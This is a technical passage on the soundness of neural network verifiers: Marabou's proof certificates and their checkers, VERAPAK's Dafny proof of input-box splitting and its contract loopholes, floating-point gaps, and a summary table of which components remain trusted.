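Preprocessing is a more serious gap, because in 2022 it ran before proof production started and had no proof of its own. If a preprocessing bug changed the example's region from −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 to 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, Marabou could produce a valid certificate for o ≤ 1.5, even though x = −1 gives an output of 2. The checker could catch this only if it compared the root of the tree with the user's original query.

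### A checker with its own proof

With proof certificates, users have to trust the checker instead of the verifier. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that the checker should therefore meet a higher standard and ideally be proved sound. Marabou's built-in checker does not meet this standard because it is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic.

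Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, replaced it with a checker that uses exact arithmetic. They proved that if the checker accepts a certificate, the query has no solution, and the proof applies to the same code that runs. It proceeds by induction on the tree, using Farkas' lemma for the leaves and the covering lemma described earlier for the splits.

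The checker also accepts splits that cut one variable's range at a constant k, so its theorem covers trees that split the input region as well as trees that split ReLUs.

Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on two sets of small networks, one for predicting vehicle collisions and one for steering a robot. The table gives the average time per query.

| Benchmark | ReLUs | Certificates checked | Solving in Marabou | Marabou's own checker | Imandra checker |
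|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collisions | 137 | 276 | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 180 | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted every certificate. The Imandra checker took nearly five times as long as solving the query, and hundreds or thousands of times as long as the C++ checker. Desmartin and colleagues attribute this partly to exact arithmetic and partly to storing vectors as lists, which are convenient for proofs but slow to use. They left out 50 certificates of 5 megabytes or more, so the times don't show how long the checker would take on a large one.

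These tests also ran without the ReLU lemmas. The Imandra checker can process lemmas, but nobody has yet proved that part of it sound. The verified checker therefore doesn't yet cover the cases where Marabou needs lemmas, which are important for larger queries. Marabou also doesn't produce proofs for the relaxations it uses on smooth functions such as the sigmoid.

The soundness theorem is about a list of equations, bounds and ReLU constraints, so users must still trust the code that translates the network file and the property into that list. If that code copies a weight incorrectly, the checker will accept a correct proof about the wrong network.

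### Certificates and the other verifiers

A verifier that learns clauses has to record why each subproblem failed, so it already keeps some of the material for a proof. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which introduced NeuralSAT, says that this record could be extended into proof certificates with minimal overhead, but does not test the extension.

The same paper argues that NeuralSAT is sound and complete because it follows an established framework. If NeuralSAT's eight penalties on SoundnessBench were for false Verified answers, a sound checker would have rejected any certificate for those answers, even if no other tool had found the counterexamples.

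Under the competition rules that Ladner and colleagues describe, a tool can return Verified without supplying any evidence. Requiring certificates would currently exclude many entrants and benchmarks, but the organisers could award extra points to tools that supply them.

### Proving the splitting code correct

Unlike a certificate, which covers one answer, a proof about the verifier's code applies to every run. Davis and colleagues took this approach with VERAPAK, the tool described earlier that passes boxes of inputs to an external verifier. They used Dafny to model the part that cuts the boxes. Dafny is a programming language that translates a program and the claims about it into formulas for the automatic solver Z3.

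The code picks some of the inputs, usually those with the widest ranges, and cuts each of those ranges into d equal slices. If it cuts M inputs, it produces dᴹ boxes. For example, with d = 4, it first cuts a rectangle 10 wide and 8 high into four strips of width 2.5, then cuts each strip into four, making 16 boxes.

Davis and colleagues state three theorems:

- The search ends, because every box has a limited budget of further splits.
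- The boxes together make up the original region, and their volumes add up to its volume.
- No two boxes overlap except along their boundaries.

About 100 of the model's roughly 400 lines describe the program, and the rest help Z3 with the proof. At first, Z3 ran out of time on the nested loops and on formulas that multiply or divide real numbers. Davis and colleagues moved the innermost loop into a separate method, hid the difficult arithmetic from Z3 except where the proof needed it, and recorded which parent each box came from so that Z3 didn't have to search for it. Dafny now checks the model in 2 minutes and 8 seconds.

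### Does equal volume imply covering?

The soundness of a Verified result depends on the boxes covering the region. Coverage is part of the second theorem, but it isn't an explicit part of the formal contract printed in the paper. The contract guarantees that there are dᴹ boxes, that each lies inside the parent, that no two overlap, and that their volumes add up to the parent's volume.

If the parent has positive width in every dimension, no two boxes in the list overlap, and their volumes add up to the parent's volume, then the boxes cover the parent. If they missed some point of the parent, they would also miss a small neighbourhood of that point, because each box includes its boundary. That neighbourhood has positive volume inside the parent, so the boxes' volumes would add up to less than the parent's. Soundness doesn't normally require disjoint boxes, but this argument does, because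 the extra volume counted in an overlap could otherwise offset the volume missing from a gap.

The contract as written has two loopholes. One is that it requires only different boxes to be disjoint, so it allows two copies of the same box. A faulty program could cut the interval from 0 to 1 into two copies of the interval from 0 to 0.5. The two boxes lie inside the parent and their lengths add up to 1, but the upper half of the interval is missing. The conditions for the inner loop, which cuts a single dimension, exclude this mistake because they compare boxes by their position in the list.

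The second loophole arises when a query fixes one of the inputs, such as when an attacker may change only part of an image. Suppose the first input ranges from 0 to 1 and the second is always 0.5. The region is then a line segment, and it and all its pieces have an area of 0, so the areas add up even if the program leaves some pieces out. The disjointness test also stops working. It counts two boxes as disjoint if one ends before or where the other begins in at least one dimension, and every box begins and ends at 0.5 in the second dimension. So two copies of the left half would pass even the conditions for the inner loop that the paper describes.

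The contract has another precondition, called nonEmptyRegion, which the paper doesn't define. If it requires every width to be positive, it closes this loophole, but the proof then doesn't apply to queries that fix an input.

VERAPAK's algorithm doesn't make either mistake. In exact arithmetic, its slices run from one end of the range to the other without a gap, and if the range has no width, each slice is identical to the parent. The weakness is that the contract doesn't require the slices to cover the parent, but adding this requirement should not be difficult. If a range starts at L, has width W > 0 and is divided into d slices, the value p belongs to slice number ⌊(p − L)·d/W⌋, counting from 0, or to the last slice if p is the top of the range. Given this formula, Z3 would not have to search for the box that contains a point.

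### From the model to the running program

The proof covers a Dafny model that uses real numbers, while VERAPAK is a Python program that uses floating-point numbers. According to the published algorithm, the program calculates the top of one slice and the bottom of the next separately, so rounding can make them differ. If it cuts the interval from 0 to 1 into ten slices in double precision, the sixth ends at 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, but the seventh begins at 6 × 0.1, which the computer evaluates as 0.6000000000000001. No double-precision number lies in this particular gap, so a network with double-precision inputs loses none of them, but a proof about all real inputs would fail to cover the real numbers in the gap. Calculating each cut point once and using it for both slices would remove the gap.

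Davis and colleagues compared the program with the model by fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs. They ran each function on 100,000 varied boxes, checked the results against the conditions in the Dafny contract, and found no violations.

These tests can find large mistakes but not small gaps, because the comparisons allow for rounding. Two numbers count as equal if they differ by at most 10⁻⁵ plus 0.01% of their size. For a region with a volume of 1, the boxes could miss about 0.01% of it and still pass the volume test.

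The volume test's fixed allowance matters more when the volume is small. A box with ten inputs, each with a range of 0.2, has a volume of about 10⁻⁷. This is far below the allowance, so the test would pass even if nearly the whole box were missing. With 784 such inputs, the volume is about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸, which rounds to 0 in double precision. Comparing the edges of neighbouring slices would be a much stronger test than comparing volumes.

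The model also relies on an unproved assumption that NumPy, a Python library, correctly sorts the inputs by the width of their ranges. This is less of a concern because a wrong sort would only change the order in which VERAPAK cuts the inputs, which could slow the search but could not leave a gap in coverage.

The largest assumption is that the external verifier is correct. The model replaces the verifier with an arbitrary choice of safe, unsafe or unknown. This is a good way to prove that the search terminates whatever the verifier returns, but it cannot rule out a false Verified result.

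### Verifying the network mathematics

The Rocq-NN-Roll prover, which Aleksandrov, Jackisch and Völlinger presented at the 2026 Computer Aided Verification conference, addresses the part that the VERAPAK proof leaves out. It works in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, and verifies hyperproperties, which are properties such as monotonicity that relate several runs of a network. Davis and colleagues describe the prover as verifying the mathematics of the network, and their own work as verifying the software that carries out such proofs.

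### What remains trusted

| Approach | What it establishes | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou with its own checker | each leaf of one answer, up to rounding | the checker's code and arithmetic, preprocessing, the translation of the network and property |
| Marabou with the Imandra checker | each leaf of one answer, exactly | Imandra, preprocessing, the translation, and the rules for ReLU lemmas if the certificate uses them |
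| VERAPAK's Dafny proof | termination and the geometry of the boxes, for every run of the model | Dafny and Z3, the external verifier, the match between the model and the Python code |
| Rocq-NN-Roll | the network mathematics | Rocq, and the description of the network and property given to it |

None of these approaches removes the difference between a network in real arithmetic and the rounded program that people deploy.

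Certificates cover more of a single answer, because the checker examines both the splits and the leaves, regardless of how the verifier found them. They would also avoid the weaknesses in the VERAPAK proof. If VERAPAK recorded each cut as a split at a constant k, a checker like the one in Imandra would use the same k for both sides, so rounding could not create a gap and inputs with a fixed value would need no special treatment. The external verifier would still have to supply a proof for every box.
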